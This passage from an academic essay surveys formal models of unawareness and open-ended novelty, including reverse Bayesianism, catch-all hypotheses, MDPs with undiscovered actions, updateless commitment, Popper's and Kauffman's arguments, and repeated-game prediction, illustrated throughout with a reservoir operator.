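These four conditions together imply that she is never unaware of anything. Suppose she is unaware of a landslide, $L$. By AU introspection, she is also unaware of the event $U(L)$. Plausibility, applied to that event, then implies that she doesn't know that she doesn't know $U(L)$. But by KU introspection there is no state in which she knows $U(L)$, so "she doesn't know $U(L)$" is true in every state and is simply $\Omega$. She therefore fails to know $\Omega$, which necessitation forbids. In symbols,

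$$U(L) \subseteq U(U(L)) \subseteq \neg K\neg K(U(L)) = \neg K(\Omega) = \varnothing.$$

Dekel and colleagues replace necessitation with a weaker requirement, that someone who is aware of $E$ knows obvious truths about it, such as "$E$ implies $E$". The model still fails, because a planner who is unaware of even one thing is then unaware of everything and knows nothing.

They trace the problem to the two roles of states in these models. A state is both the analyst's description of how the world might be and a possibility that the planner considers. If she hasn't thought of landslides, the possibilities she considers shouldn't specify whether one occurs, but in a standard model every state does.

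*Interactive Unawareness* (Heifetz, Meier and Schipper, 2004) therefore uses a separate state space for each vocabulary. With two facts, flood and landslide, there are four spaces. The richest has four states, each specifying whether there is a flood and whether there is a landslide. Two smaller spaces have two states each and specify only one of these facts, and the last has a single state that specifies neither. In the spaces that can describe landslides, the states with a landslide make up the event "landslide" and the other states make up "no landslide". A state that specifies only whether there is a flood belongs to neither event. An operator who considers only such states is unaware of landslides.

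The proof now fails at its last step. "The operator doesn't know $U(L)$" is true in every state that can describe landslides, but not in every state of the model. She can therefore fail to know that statement and still know every obvious truth in her own vocabulary. All three conditions on unawareness hold, and so does necessitation.

The model also works for several people. Heifetz and colleagues describe a firm whose owner has thought of a possible lawsuit but not a possible invention, and a buyer who has thought only of the invention. Both can be willing to trade, although standard theorems rule out purely speculative trade between people who are commonly known to be rational.

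Fritz and Lederman think Dekel and colleagues gave up on standard models too early. Dekel and colleagues' proof applies the three conditions in every state, including states included only to represent what the planner considers possible. Fritz and Lederman require the conditions only in states that represent real situations, and construct a three-state model in which the planner is unaware of something and necessitation still holds. *A partial-state space model of unawareness* (2024) also questions the conditions, but because being aware of an event differs from being aware of a sentence describing it.

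Fritz and Lederman also found a simpler impossibility result. Suppose that anyone aware of "not $p$" is aware of $p$, and that anyone aware of "$p$ and $q$" is aware of each part. In a standard model, $E$ is the same event as "$E$ and $\Omega$", so someone aware of $E$ is aware of $\Omega$. Since $\Omega$ is the negation of the empty event, she is also aware of the empty event. The empty event is the same as "the empty event and $F$" for any $F$, so she is aware of every event. Fritz and Lederman reply that some important kinds of awareness don't carry over from a conjunction to its parts.

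All these models describe unawareness from the viewpoint of an analyst who can see the whole structure. An operator who has never thought of landslides can't consult the richer spaces to see what she is missing, so she needs a rule for what to do when something new occurs to her.

### Reverse Bayesianism

Bayes' rule can't raise a probability from zero, so it can't make room for a new possibility. Karni and Vierø (2010), in *Reverse Bayesianism*, proposed a rule for growing lists, and their article appeared in its final form in 2013. When a new possibility appears, the old ones give up probability in proportion, so that the ratios between them stay the same:

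$$\frac{P_{\text{new}}(A)}{P_{\text{new}}(B)} = \frac{P_{\text{old}}(A)}{P_{\text{old}}(B)}$$

Suppose a reservoir appears to be losing water, and its engineers give a probability of 0.6 to a leak and 0.4 to a faulty gauge. Then someone suggests that farmers are pumping water out at night, and the engineers give this a probability of 0.10. The old explanations share the remaining 0.90 in the same 3 to 2 ratio as before, which gives 0.54 and 0.36. If a night patrol later rules out the pumping, Bayes' rule divides both numbers by 0.9 and restores 0.6 and 0.4. Keeping the ratio fixed when adding a new explanation is called reverse Bayesianism because it runs this update backwards. It doesn't determine what probability the new explanation should get.

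Karni and Vierø derive the rule from assumptions about choice. Roughly, if two bets pay the same in the new case, discovering that case gives you no reason to change your preference between them. In their model, a state specifies the consequence of every act, so new consequences and new acts change the set of states differently. With two acts and two consequences, there are four states. Adding a third consequence raises the number to nine, and the five new states take probability from the original four. Adding a third act instead splits each of the original four states into two, which share its probability.

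People can also discover a new link between an act and a consequence when they already knew about both. French doctors in Panama stood the legs of hospital beds in bowls of water to keep ants away, and mosquitoes carrying yellow fever bred in the bowls. The doctors knew about the bowls and the fever, but hadn't thought that the bowls could contribute to the fever. Karni and Vierø model this kind of discovery by raising the link's probability from zero and again reducing the probabilities of the other states in proportion.

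The philosopher Anna Mahtani objected in 2021 that the rule can contradict itself. You are staying in a flat that your friend Bob, a tenant, shares with his landlord, and you hear someone singing in the shower. You give "Bob" and "the landlord" a probability of 0.5 each. Then it occurs to you that there may be another tenant, and you give that person 0.2. The rule leaves Bob and the landlord with 0.4 each. The probability that a tenant is singing is now 0.6, but it was 0.5 when Bob was the only tenant you had in mind. The ratio of "tenant" to "landlord" has therefore gone from 1 to 1.5. The rule can preserve both this ratio and the ratio of "Bob" to "the landlord" only if the other tenant gets zero.

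A defender can answer that the rule applies to the old states, and that "a tenant is singing" now refers to a larger event than before. This removes the contradiction, but the planner must then know which of her old descriptions still refer to the same possibilities.

The philosophers Katie Steele and Orri Stefánsson gave cases in which thinking of something new should change the relative probabilities of two old possibilities. In one, you don't know whether the local cinema is showing a thriller or a comedy, and you think them equally likely. Then you realise that the film's language may be simple or difficult. The owner likes simple things, and thrillers tend to have simple language, so a thriller now seems more likely. If simple language has a probability of 0.8, and a thriller has a probability of 0.7 given simple language and 0.2 given difficult language, the probability of a thriller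 rises from 0.5 to 0.8 × 0.7 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.6.

*Unforeseen Evidence* (2019) offers a partial repair in which the planner first enlarges her list and then conditions on evidence. Reverse Bayesianism is the special case in which the second step changes nothing. In the cinema case, however, you learn no new fact, but realise that something you already knew, the owner's taste, matters. Philosophers of science call this the problem of old evidence, and no simple rule for ratios deals with it.

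Reverse Bayesianism therefore works best as a default for discoveries that have no bearing on the old possibilities. *Predicting the Unpredictable under Subjective Expected Utility* (2024) studies one such setting, in which someone draws objects from a population and finds a new kind. For example, catching a new species of beetle usually gives no reason to change the estimated relative frequencies of the species already found.

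### What is "none of the above" worth?

A planner who has been surprised before may expect more surprises and reserve some probability for them. This probability goes to what the philosopher Abner Shimony in 1970 named the *catch-all hypothesis*, the hypothesis that something not on the planner's list is true. Assigning the probability is easy, but making a decision also requires a utility for the hypothesis, and learning from evidence requires its likelihood, which is the probability of that evidence if the hypothesis is true.

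Karni and Vierø (2014), in *Awareness of Unawareness*, add a consequence $x$, meaning "none of the above". In their example, an old drug and a new one may each succeed, fail or have an effect nobody has imagined. This gives nine states, only four of which can be fully described.

They give $x$ a utility, which they interpret as the person's fear of the unknown or excitement about it. Suppose success is worth 1, failure is worth 0 and the unknown is worth $u$. The new drug succeeds with probability 0.8 and has an unknown effect with probability 0.1, while the figures for the old drug are 0.7 and 0.02. The new drug is better if

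$$0.8 + 0.1u > 0.7 + 0.02u,$$

that is, if $u$ is greater than −1.25. So the choice depends on how bad an effect would be that nobody can describe.

Karni and Vierø want to infer $u$ from choices between bets, but a bet that pays $x$ if both drugs simply succeed cannot be settled, because in that case there is no discovered effect to pay out. They therefore let bets pay $x$ only in states where someone discovers an unknown effect, and these bets are enough to give $u$ a definite value. This value measures an attitude, so it can predict which drug a nervous patient will choose, but it is not evidence of how harmful the unknown effects are.

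Likelihoods cause a different problem. Return to the missing water, before anyone has thought of the farmers, and suppose the engineers give 0.54 to a leak, 0.36 to a faulty gauge and 0.10 to the catch-all. They then notice that the losses stop every Sunday. Say this has a probability of 0.01 if there is a leak, 0.02 if the gauge is faulty and $q$ if the explanation is something else. By Bayes' rule, the new probability of the catch-all is

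$$\frac{0.10\,q}{0.0054 + 0.0072 + 0.10\,q}.$$

This is about 7 per cent if $q$ is 0.01 and about 80 per cent if $q$ is 0.5. To choose $q$, the engineers would need some idea of what the other explanations are, but those explanations would then no longer be part of the catch-all. The philosopher Wesley Salmon thought this problem intractable, and in 1990 he recommended comparing only the hypotheses on the list. In that comparison, the faulty gauge is favoured over the leak by 4 to 3, whatever $q$ is. The engineers can use this to decide which of the two to investigate first, but not whether to look for a third explanation.

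When someone does think of the farmers, the engineers can take the new probability out of the reserve. *Unforeseen Evidence* describes such a reserve as a collection of what nobody yet understands, which each discovery divides further. If the farmers get 0.04 of the 0.10, the reserve keeps 0.06 and the probabilities of the old explanations don't change. Karni and Vierø's model also allows the reserve to grow or stay the same after a discovery. They point out that explorers who mapped the Earth left fewer regions to discover, while the discovery of atoms and of the structure of DNA raised new questions and made people's ignorance seem larger.

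### When can a planner find the actions it is missing?

A planner can search for possibilities it has not thought of instead of assigning them a value. *MDPs with Unawareness* (Halpern, Rong and Saxena, 2014) studies when this works. An MDP, or Markov decision process, is a standard model of planning in which each action moves the world from one state to another with some probability and earns a reward. In the paper's model, the planner knows only some of the actions. Unknown states matter less than unknown actions, because the planner will discover those states when a known action leads to them.

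They add an action called *explore*, which leaves the state unchanged and may reveal a new action. Thinking about the next move in chess is an example. Let $D(j,t)$ be the probability of discovering an action on the $t$-th attempt in a given state, if $j$ actions are still missing there and the first $t-1$ attempts have failed. The planner knows $D$, which never falls as $j$ rises. The hardest case is a state with a single missing action, so the results depend mainly on $D(1,t)$.

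Suppose $D(1,t)$ is always less than 1 and

$$\sum_{t=1}^{\infty} D(1,t) < \infty.$$

If the sum of $D(1,t)$ is finite, there is some fixed shortfall that no method can be sure to avoid, provided that the planner starts with at least two states, some action is missing, and the highest possible reward exceeds what the known actions can earn. With only one state, the condition uses $D(j,t)$ instead, where $j$ is the actual number of missing actions. If the sum of $D(1,t)$ is infinite, the URMAX algorithm learns to act nearly optimally. For any margin and any chance of failure above zero, it eventually comes within that margin of the best average reward with at most that chance of failing.

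The table shows what the condition means for a planner with one missing action.

| $D(1,t)$ | Chance of still missing the action after $t$ attempts | Attempts for a 99% chance of finding it | Attempts for a 99.99% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | $0.99^t$ | 459 | 917 |
| $1/(t+1)$ | $1/(t+1)$ | 99 | 9,999 |
| $1/(t+1)^2$ | $\frac{t+2}{2(t+1)}$, always above one half | Impossible | Impossible |

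In the last row, an example from the paper, the planner knows that exactly one action is missing and how much it would earn, yet about half the time she never finds it. Halpern and colleagues compare her to a mathematician who knows what a proof would be worth but not how to construct it.

How quickly the planner can learn depends on how fast the sum grows. If the sum over the first $T$ attempts is at least a positive multiple of $\ln T$, plus a constant, she can learn in polynomial time, meaning that the time grows only as a power of the number of states and actions, the precision she wants and the other quantities that describe the problem. If the sum is only at least a positive multiple of $\ln(\ln T + 1)$, plus a constant, she is guaranteed to learn only in exponential time. A matching lower bound shows that a sum that grows this slowly does require exponential time. For example, if the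 chance of still missing the action falls as $1/\ln T$, reducing it to 1 per cent takes $e^{100}$ attempts, or about $10^{43}$.

The favourable case is common in engineering. A designer can divide a helicopter's controls into finitely many combinations and test them at random. Each attempt then has the same chance of finding a particular useful action, and learning takes polynomial time. Unlike this designer, a planner who lacks the right concept has not described the space that contains the missing action.

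$D$ is also the planner's own estimate. URMAX uses it to decide when to stop exploring, so a wrong estimate undermines the guarantee. A planner who believes that each attempt has a 1 per cent chance of success will stop after about 460 failures, 99 per cent sure that nothing is missing. If the real chance on attempt $t$ is $1/(t+1)^2$, she would fail that many times in a row about half the time even when an action remains to be found. The assumption that more missing actions never make discovery harder also matters. *MDPs with Unawareness* (Halpern, Rong and Saxena, 2010), an earlier version of the paper, gives a case without it in which a planner succeeds if she knows an upper limit on the number of actions but can do arbitrarily badly if she doesn't.

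Other people can tell a planner about possibilities that its own exploration misses. *Reasoning about Unforeseen Possibilities During Policy Learning* (Innes, Lascarides and colleagues, 2018) describes a program that grows barley and gets a deformed crop, despite choosing what it thought were the best seed and fertiliser. Planting more barley is unlikely to lead it to discover fungicide. A neighbour tells it about a fungus that spreads in hot weather, and the program adds the fungus to its model, fungicide to its actions and the effect of both to its estimate of rewards. It can't check past harvests for fungus, because it wasn't recording that variable.

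In simulations on randomly generated problems, programs of this kind learned the best policy even when they began without some of the variables it depended on. Innes and colleagues assume, however, that the expert knows the whole problem and always gives sincere, competent and relevant advice. The program's first model is incomplete but contains no variables that don't belong. Their method can therefore teach a program about possibilities the expert already knows, but it doesn't help with those nobody knows, such as a fungus that no farmer has heard of.

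### Should a planner bind itself before it knows the possibilities?

Some planners have a reason to fix a policy early and keep to it. In Vladimir Nesov's 2009 thought experiment, a reliable predictor tosses a fair coin. On tails, it asks you for $100. On heads, it gives you $10,000, but only if it predicts that you would pay on tails. Before the toss, a policy of paying is worth half of $10,000 minus half of $100, or $4,950, but once the coin has landed tails, paying only costs you $100. Decision theorists call an agent *updateless* if it chooses the policy that was best when judged from the start and follows it even in cases like this.

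Suppose the agent had never imagined such a predictor. Its old policy might be to refuse all requests for money from strangers, and a strict updateless agent would keep to that. In 2023 Nicolas Macé, Jesse Clifton and a co-author proposed an alternative, *open-minded updatelessness*. When the agent becomes aware of a new possibility, it adds that possibility to its original prior and works out which policy would have been best from that starting point. It still doesn't condition on the coin having landed tails, so in this example it will pay.

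A planner might want to abandon a commitment because a risk it considered has materialised, or because it has discovered a possibility it never considered. Suppose a dam's operator promises farmers 40 units of water even in a drought, and they plant accordingly. If a long drought comes, the operator should keep the promise, because it considered droughts when making the promise and the risk was worth taking. But suppose a geologist finds that a low reservoir makes the hillside unstable. The operator never considered this, so it can reconsider whether the promise would have been sensible had it taken that possibility into account. If it keeps the promise without doing so, it could cause a landslide that floods the town.

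Reopening the policy brings back the problems of reverse Bayesianism. The agent has to give the new possibility the probability it would have had before the evidence that brought it to mind, even though the agent is only thinking about predictors because one made a request. The result can also depend on which other possibilities the agent thinks of. A second predictor might make the same request after tails but reward people who would refuse. If the agent gives both predictors equal weight, paying is worth $2,450 on average and refusing is worth $2,500.

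If an agent reconsiders its commitments whenever its awareness grows, an opponent can also try to manipulate it by choosing which possibilities it hears about. Its promises and threats have less influence on people who expect them to lapse. Firm commitment makes sense when the planner knows the range of situations well and others rely on her word. A binding policy for all future situations is much harder to defend, because she adopts it when she knows least about what those situations will be.

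### Does unawareness leave the total value of an action undetermined?

Anthony DiGiovanni argued in a series of essays in 2025 that unawareness entirely undermines planning that aims to do the most good overall, counting everyone affected, however far away or far in the future.

1. This person should compare actions by the total value of all their consequences.
2. She is aware of most of those consequences only coarsely, if at all. She can think of "people settle other planets", for example, but not of the many different societies this might include, some wonderful and some terrible.
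3. A coarse possibility has no single justified value, because its value depends on how much weight each unimagined case inside it should get, and nothing in her evidence favours one weighting. She should therefore use a range of values.
4. She has reason to prefer one action to another only if it comes out better on every weighting that her evidence allows.
5. For real choices the ranges are so wide that each action comes out better on some weightings and worse on others.

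It follows that neither action is better for doing the most good, but they aren't equally good either. Suppose action $A$ is 10 units better than action $B$ on the consequences she can describe. There is also a 5 per cent chance of some change that she can describe only coarsely, in which case the difference between $A$ and $B$ is anywhere from −1,000 to +1,200. This adds between −50 and +60, so the total difference is between −40 and +70. If the actions were exactly equal, improving $A$ by 1 unit would make it the better action. Here it only moves the range to between −39 and +71, which still includes zero.

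The planner has to choose, but that doesn't show that there is a best choice. She could drop the range and use its middle as her best guess, which favours $A$ by 15 units. But the middle depends on how she describes the possibilities, and dividing the unknown cases differently would give a different middle.

The philosopher Adam Elga gave a stronger argument for sharp numbers in 2010. He imagined someone with a range of probabilities for a hypothesis who is offered two bets in a row. The first loses $10 if the hypothesis is true and wins $15 if it is false. The second wins $15 if the hypothesis is true and loses $10 if it is false. Accepting both earns her $5 whether or not the hypothesis is true. But if her range runs from 10 to 80 per cent, each bet has a positive expected value at some probabilities in the range and a negative one at others, so she may refuse both. She can avoid this by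 choosing one policy for both offers and accepting both. Elga's case therefore shows that a planner with ranges should consider her decisions together, but not that she should have a single number.

Another reply is that the ranges are not so wide. People have long succeeded by keeping reserves, gathering knowledge and avoiding irreversible losses, and these practices seem likely to help in situations nobody has imagined. DiGiovanni answers that this record covers only the effects people could observe. Knowledge and wealth have helped people reach their goals, but whether they will improve the total over the whole future depends on who uses them and for what, which is itself a coarse possibility. This answer is convincing about the far future but much less so about the next few decades, for which the record is direct evidence.

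The planner can also change her aim. DiGiovanni, Clifton, Macé and Sylvester Kollin explored one such proposal in 2025, which they call *bracketing*. The planner sets aside the consequences where she has no idea whether an action helps or harms, and decides based on the rest. In the example she would choose $A$ for its 10 units. The drawbacks are that she no longer compares actions by their total value and that her choice can depend on how she divides up the consequences.

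The argument is weakest where the goal is limited. The reservoir's operator is responsible for one valley over a few decades, and only so much harm can come to its people, farms and river in that time. If the difference in the unknown case lies between −100 and +100 instead, a 5 per cent chance of that case shifts the comparison by at most 5 units either way, and $A$ is still better by at least 5.

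## Can the list of possible futures ever be complete?

A planner that keeps discovering new possibilities may never complete its list of them. The list would eventually be complete if the world contained only so many kinds of thing, but the philosopher Karl Popper and the theoretical biologist Stuart Kauffman gave reasons to doubt that it ever will be. Popper argued that people will keep learning things they can't foresee, and Kauffman that organisms and tools will keep acquiring new uses.

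### Popper's argument from the growth of knowledge

In *The Poverty of Historicism* (1957), Popper attacked theories that claim to foretell the course of history from its laws or rhythms. Marx's theory, in which capitalism must give way to socialism, was one of his main targets. McDonough (2021), in *Popper's Argument against Spengler's "Historicism"*, goes through Popper's own summary of the argument, which has five steps:

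1. The growth of human knowledge strongly influences the course of history.
2. We can't predict, by rational or scientific methods, how our scientific knowledge will grow.
3. We therefore can't predict the course of history.
4. There can therefore be no theory of history that works like theoretical physics.
5. Theories that claim to foretell history therefore fail.

The first premise is hard to deny. McDonough's example is Thomas Malthus, who predicted mass starvation because resources were limited and the population was growing. He couldn't have known what people would later learn about growing food and limiting births.

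But the third step follows only for the parts of history that depend on what people learn. No discovery will change the date of the next eclipse. Popper himself allowed limited predictions about what will happen under stated conditions, such as the effect of a particular tax cut on next year's growth. For a dam operator, new knowledge is unlikely to change next month's demand for water, but demand in 30 years depends on whether someone breeds a crop that needs half as much water.

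Popper considered the second premise decisive, and supported it with the remark that "we cannot know today what we shall only know tomorrow". This is true by definition, but a planner who can't predict an answer can still list the possible answers. If a trial of the new crop ends in June, nobody knows the result in January, but the operator can already write one plan for success and another for failure. For the list to be incomplete, some discoveries must answer questions that nobody has yet thought to ask. The history of science contains many such discoveries, but Popper's remark doesn't establish that there will always be more.

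### Can anyone else predict what we will learn?

Popper said he also had a formal proof of the second premise. It considers a scientific predictor, either a person or a machine, calculating its own future results. The calculation can't finish before the predictor reaches those results, so it comes too late to be a prediction. Popper also applied the argument to societies of predictors.

The proof that we can't predict our own future knowledge doesn't rule out an outsider predicting it. If a slow computer is searching for large prime numbers, a faster one running the same program can print today what the slow one will find next month. Similarly, a teacher can often predict which theorem a good student will prove next.

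The outsider must be ahead of the people it predicts, because it can foresee the content of a discovery only by making that discovery first. A planner that understood physics, farming and the habits of researchers better than anyone could perhaps do this for human science. However, its own later discoveries would also affect history, probably more than anyone else's, and Popper's proof does apply to those. It could keep them from affecting its plan only by refusing to use them.

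McDonough traces the second premise to another of Popper's beliefs, that the world resembles clouds more than clocks. If history is partly a matter of chance, even an outsider can't predict it exactly. But chance alone doesn't make a list of possible futures incomplete, since a die roll is unpredictable but has only six possible outcomes.

### Kauffman's argument from new uses

Longo, Montévil and Kauffman (2012), in *No entailing laws, but enablement in the evolution of the biosphere*, claim that the possible outcomes of evolution can't be listed in advance the way a die's can. In physics, a theorist first chooses the variables that matter, such as position and momentum, and these define a *phase space*, the set of all states the system could be in. They argue that biologists can't do this in advance because the variables that matter in evolution are the functions of organs and the conditions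 organisms live in, and evolution keeps producing new ones.

Longo and colleagues' main example is the swim bladder, which lets a fish float at a constant depth. They think it began when water got into the lungs of some lungfish, leaving a sac that held both air and water. Regulating depth then became a function that natural selection could act on. The swim bladder also created a new habitat, and a worm or bacterium might evolve to live only there. The bladder makes that evolution possible but doesn't cause it, a relation they call "enablement".

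They then ask whether anyone could name every existing human trait that might acquire a new function in the next three million years. They answer no, because nobody can name all the environments in which selection might act or all the features that might matter, or tell when the list is finished. If they are right, nobody can assign probabilities either, because that requires a set of possible outcomes.

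Roli, Jaeger and Kauffman (2022), in *How Organisms Come to Know the World*, make a similar argument about tools. A screwdriver is for turning screws, but it can also open a tin of paint, wedge a door or scrape putty off a window. Roli and colleagues call the number of its uses "indefinite", meaning that nobody can know the uses in advance, not that the number is infinite. They also argue that one use can't be deduced from another. Someone who uses an engine block as a paperweight only needs it to be heavy, and can ignore the sharp corners that make it good for cracking coconuts.

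These examples show convincingly that no person has a method for listing all uses, and they make such a method hard to imagine, but they do not prove that none exists.

Roli and colleagues also conclude that algorithms can't discover new uses and that only organisms can. This doesn't follow. Suppose a robot has to open a coconut and has 50 objects and 20 ways of moving each. It can try all 1,000 combinations, in reality or in a physics simulation, and see which ones break the shell. It doesn't need a list of uses, or a way to deduce one use from another. Roli and colleagues reply that many solutions take several steps, none of which brings visible progress until the last, so the robot would depend on luck. With five such steps there are $1{,}000^5$, or $10^{15}$, sequences to try. That makes the search very long, but it isn't a reason to think that organisms can do something no algorithm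 can.

They also consider programs that learn from data, and argue that the training set-up already implicitly contains whatever such a program can find. But by that standard, the laws of physics already contain every human invention. Their argument about goals is stronger. The robot tests for broken coconuts because someone told it to, and a complete list of uses for an engine block would have to include uses that serve goals nobody has formed yet.

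### Finite states and low-level descriptions

One reply to Kauffman is that the list must be finite. In 1981 the physicist Jacob Bekenstein argued that a region of radius $R$ containing energy $E$ can hold at most

$$\frac{2\pi R E}{\hbar c \ln 2}$$

bits of information, where $\hbar$ is the reduced Planck constant and $c$ the speed of light. A sphere of 10 km radius around the reservoir, about half of it rock, contains roughly $6 \times 10^{15}$ kg of matter. Its limit is about $10^{63}$ bits, so it has at most about $2^{10^{63}}$ distinguishable states. If Bekenstein was right, every landslide, crop and machine that could ever exist in the valley is among them.

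No planner could write out that list, because the universe doesn't contain enough matter to store it. Rain, people and radio signals also enter the valley from outside, so a list of its internal states leaves out much of what determines its future. Roli and colleagues never claimed that the uses of a screwdriver are infinite, so a finite total doesn't rebut their argument.

A more useful reply is that a planner can describe things without listing them. A protein that is 200 amino acids long is a sequence of 200 items, each one of 20 kinds. This description covers all $20^{200}$ such proteins, or about $10^{260}$. Longo and colleagues point out that the universe will never have time to make more than a tiny fraction of them. Even so, the description already covers any new protein of this length that evolution produces. In the same way, a planner could describe the valley by its atoms and the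 laws they obey. A swim bladder and a screwdriver in a tin of paint are both arrangements of atoms, so new kinds of thing like these would never require a new state space.

Longo and colleagues can accept most of this, including that physics can explain a heart once it has evolved. Physicists can even work with a system whose number of particles changes, because they already know what properties any extra particle could have. Their objection is that a description in terms of atoms doesn't identify which arrangements are hearts, or which of them matter.

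A screen of 1,000 by 1,000 pixels, each black or white, can show $2^{1{,}000{,}000}$ images, including a diagram of every machine that anyone will ever draw at that resolution. A computer could start printing these images today, but it would not be inventing anything, because someone would still have to pick out the diagrams of working machines from the noise, and that is most of the work of inventing them. A planner with a complete physical description of the valley has the same problem, because the description covers disasters the planner has never thought of but does not identify them as disasters.

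How serious this problem is depends on what the planner needs to recognise. "The water is above the top of the dam" is easy to check from the positions of the molecules, whatever pushed the water up. "The fish population is healthy" is harder to check, but a biologist could write a reasonable test. "The farmers have been cheated" depends on promises, customs and perhaps laws that don't exist yet, and nobody knows how to state it in terms of atoms.

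### When classes of outcome are enough

The easy case suggests that a planner may not need to know every way the future could go. The planner can instead divide futures into classes, such as those in which water flows over the dam and those in which it doesn't. These two classes cover every possible future, including those with causes nobody has imagined. An engineer can make the spillway wide enough for a given flow without knowing whether the water will come from rain, melting snow or a burst lake upstream.

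A list of classes can easily cover every possible future, since the single class "something happens" does so. But a class is useful for planning only if one response is good enough for everything in it. Suppose a dam operator opens the gates whenever the water passes a danger mark. This works if the cause is heavy rain. If a landslide has also blocked the river below the town, however, the released water will collect behind the blockage and flood the streets. Both cases belong to the class "water above the danger mark", and the operator cannot know that this class is too broad without thinking of the second case or one like it.

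The classes also have to separate the outcomes people care about, such as whether the fish survive. So classes work best for a limited task where few quantities matter and the same response suits many causes. Much of engineering is like this, which is why a dam can withstand problems whose causes nobody listed. Classes work worst for a planner responsible for everything people value, because new kinds of thing can change which distinctions matter.

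### Open-endedness depends on the observer

Popper and Kauffman both describe a world that never stops producing surprises. *Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence* (Hughes, Dennis and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2024) turns this idea into a definition. The definition applies to a system that produces a sequence of artefacts, such as aircraft designs, scientific papers or game strategies. An observer studies the first $t$ artefacts and then tries to predict a later one, number $T$. Let $\ell(t,T)$ be the size of the error, under a measure chosen beforehand, and let $\mathbf{E}$ denote the average over chance.

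The system is *novel* if, however much the observer has seen, there is always a harder artefact further ahead:

$$\forall t,\ \forall T>t,\ \exists T'>T:\quad \mathbf{E}[\ell(t,T')] > \mathbf{E}[\ell(t,T)]$$

It is *learnable* if seeing more of the past always makes any given later artefact easier to predict:

$$\forall T,\ \forall t<t'<T:\quad \mathbf{E}[\ell(t',T)] < \mathbf{E}[\ell(t,T)]$$

The system is *open-ended* for that observer if both conditions hold. Both hold if, for example, the average error is $T-t$. After 10 artefacts, the error is 10 for number 20 and 20 for number 30, so later artefacts are always harder to predict. After 15 artefacts, the error for number 20 has fallen to 5, so the observer is learning.

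| System | Observer | Novel? | Learnable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Television showing random noise | Anyone | Not once the observer has learned the odds | Yes, until then |
| Television switching between unrelated random channels | Anyone | Yes | No |
| Series of new aircraft designs | Mouse | Yes | No |
| The same designs | Engineering student | Yes | Yes |
| The same designs | Alien expert in aircraft | No | Yes |

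The last three rows matter most for a stronger planner. The designs are the same each time, but only the student finds them open-ended. Longo and colleagues can't name the future functions of human organs, but this is evidence about human observers. A planner with far more knowledge might be in the alien's position and find few surprises in a world that people find inexhaustible. In an example from Hughes and colleagues, someone who already knew perfect play in Go, and cared only about how often AlphaZero's successive strategies beat perfect play, would find none of them novel.

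The planner may not be in that position, however. The definition allows a system to be its own observer, so a planner that finds human science predictable may still find its own discoveries open-ended, as Popper's proof would suggest. Hughes and colleagues think that observers whose predictions come to approximate Solomonoff's ideal method would eventually agree on which systems are open-ended, but no real planner can carry out that method exactly.

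The definition also doesn't account for how large the surprises are. Errors of 0.9, 0.99, 0.999 and so on keep rising but never reach 1. A dam operator could handle that kind of novelty by leaving a fixed margin, but no fixed margin would cover errors that grow without limit.

The people supervising a strong planner are also observers. Once its plans are too advanced for them to learn from, studying earlier plans no longer helps them anticipate the next one, and they move from the student's row of the table to the mouse's. Hughes and colleagues therefore treat human observers as the most important ones for safety.

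### Does training on ever-new environments help?

If nobody can list every situation, a designer might train a program on a constant supply of new ones and hope it learns to cope with the rest. Samvelyan (2024), in *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds*, tested one such method, MAESTRO, on two competitive games. In LaserTag, players hunt each other among walls, and in MultiCarRacing, they race cars around a track.

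MAESTRO keeps a population of opponents and, for each one, a store of levels on which the learning program had high *regret*, the gap between its score and the best score it could have got. It then trains the program on the pairs of level and opponent with the highest regret. It has to choose them as pairs because the hardest level on average and the hardest opponent on average may not make the hardest combination. As training went on, the LaserTag levels gained more walls and the racetracks gained more sharp turns.

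Samvelyan then tested the programs on human-designed levels that they had not trained on, including copies of Formula 1 circuits. He repeated the training 10 times for LaserTag and 5 times for the racing game, and concludes that the method makes programs progressively more robust and general. This supports the idea that varied practice prepares a program for situations that aren't on any list.

The new situations were still of a familiar kind, because a Formula 1 circuit consists of straights and bends, like the tracks in training. Roli and colleagues compare the possibilities inside a computer program to Lego bricks, whose shapes determine beforehand the huge number of ways they can fit together. Someone with sticky tape and a knife can build things that the shapes alone don't allow. The Formula 1 test shows that a program can cope with new combinations of familiar elements, but it doesn't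 test whether a program can cope with possibilities that weren't determined beforehand.

A larger experiment, DeepMind's AdA, gives some idea of how far a fixed set of building blocks can go. The program learned in a simulated three-dimensional world with 25 billion possible tasks, and a procedure kept choosing the ones it could learn most from. It gradually became able to solve a wider range of tasks it had never practised. According to Hughes and colleagues, however, the novelty began to level off after about a month of training. They attribute the slowdown to the limited size of both the program and the set of tasks, since enlarging either one widened the range of what the program could do.

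Even extensive practice at a familiar game can leave gaps. Samvelyan also searched for weaknesses in TiZero, a strong program that plays simulated football. His method, MADRID, divides the pitch into 160 cells according to the position of the ball. In each cell it makes small changes to the starting positions and keeps those in which TiZero does worst compared with another policy playing from the same start. The search found varied situations that TiZero handled badly, including some involving the offside rule. Hughes and colleagues make the same point about the attacks on KataGo, which they say show that a system can keep producing new and instructive strategies without ever exploring the whole game.

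## Can a planner correctly predict other agents that are predicting it?

Neither a reservoir operator's forecast nor the data she collects to improve it changes how much rain falls. But if she is predicting an agent who is also trying to predict her, what he does depends on what he expects her to do, which depends on what she expects him to do. To predict him, she needs a model of him that includes his model of her, which in turn includes her model of him, and so on. It isn't obvious that both models can be right at once.

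### Matching pennies on two canals

Suppose a farmer steals water every night from one of two canals, north or south, and an inspector can watch only one of them. She takes a point from him if they choose the same canal, and he takes a point from her if they don't. Game theorists call this *matching pennies*. A strategy for playing it night after night sets a player's choice, or the odds of each choice, after every possible history of play. Two strategies form a *Nash equilibrium* if neither player could do better by changing only their own. The only equilibrium is for both to toss a fair coin every night.

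Nachbar (1996), in *Prediction, Optimization, and Learning in Repeated Games*, works through a case in which each player considers only three strategies for the other: always north, always south, and a fair coin every night. Say the inspector gives each a probability of one third, and the farmer pumps from the north canal on the first night. This rules out "always south", and Bayes' rule leaves 2/3 for "always north" and 1/3 for the coin. The probability of north on the second night is then 5/6, so she watches north. One best strategy for her is to keep watching the canal he used on the first night. If he ever switches, only the coin is left, and both canals are then equally good to watch. Her strategy isn't one of the three he considers, because it depends on what he did. By the same reasoning, he should keep using the canal she didn't watch on the first night, which isn't one of the three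 she considers.

Suppose both choose north on the first night. From then on she watches north, he pumps from the south, and he wins every night. His switch from north to south ruled out both fixed strategies, leaving the coin as her only hypothesis. After a hundred nights of south in a row, which a fair coin produces with probability $2^{-100}$, she still expects north with probability one half. She never works out his actual strategy because she gave it no probability to begin with.

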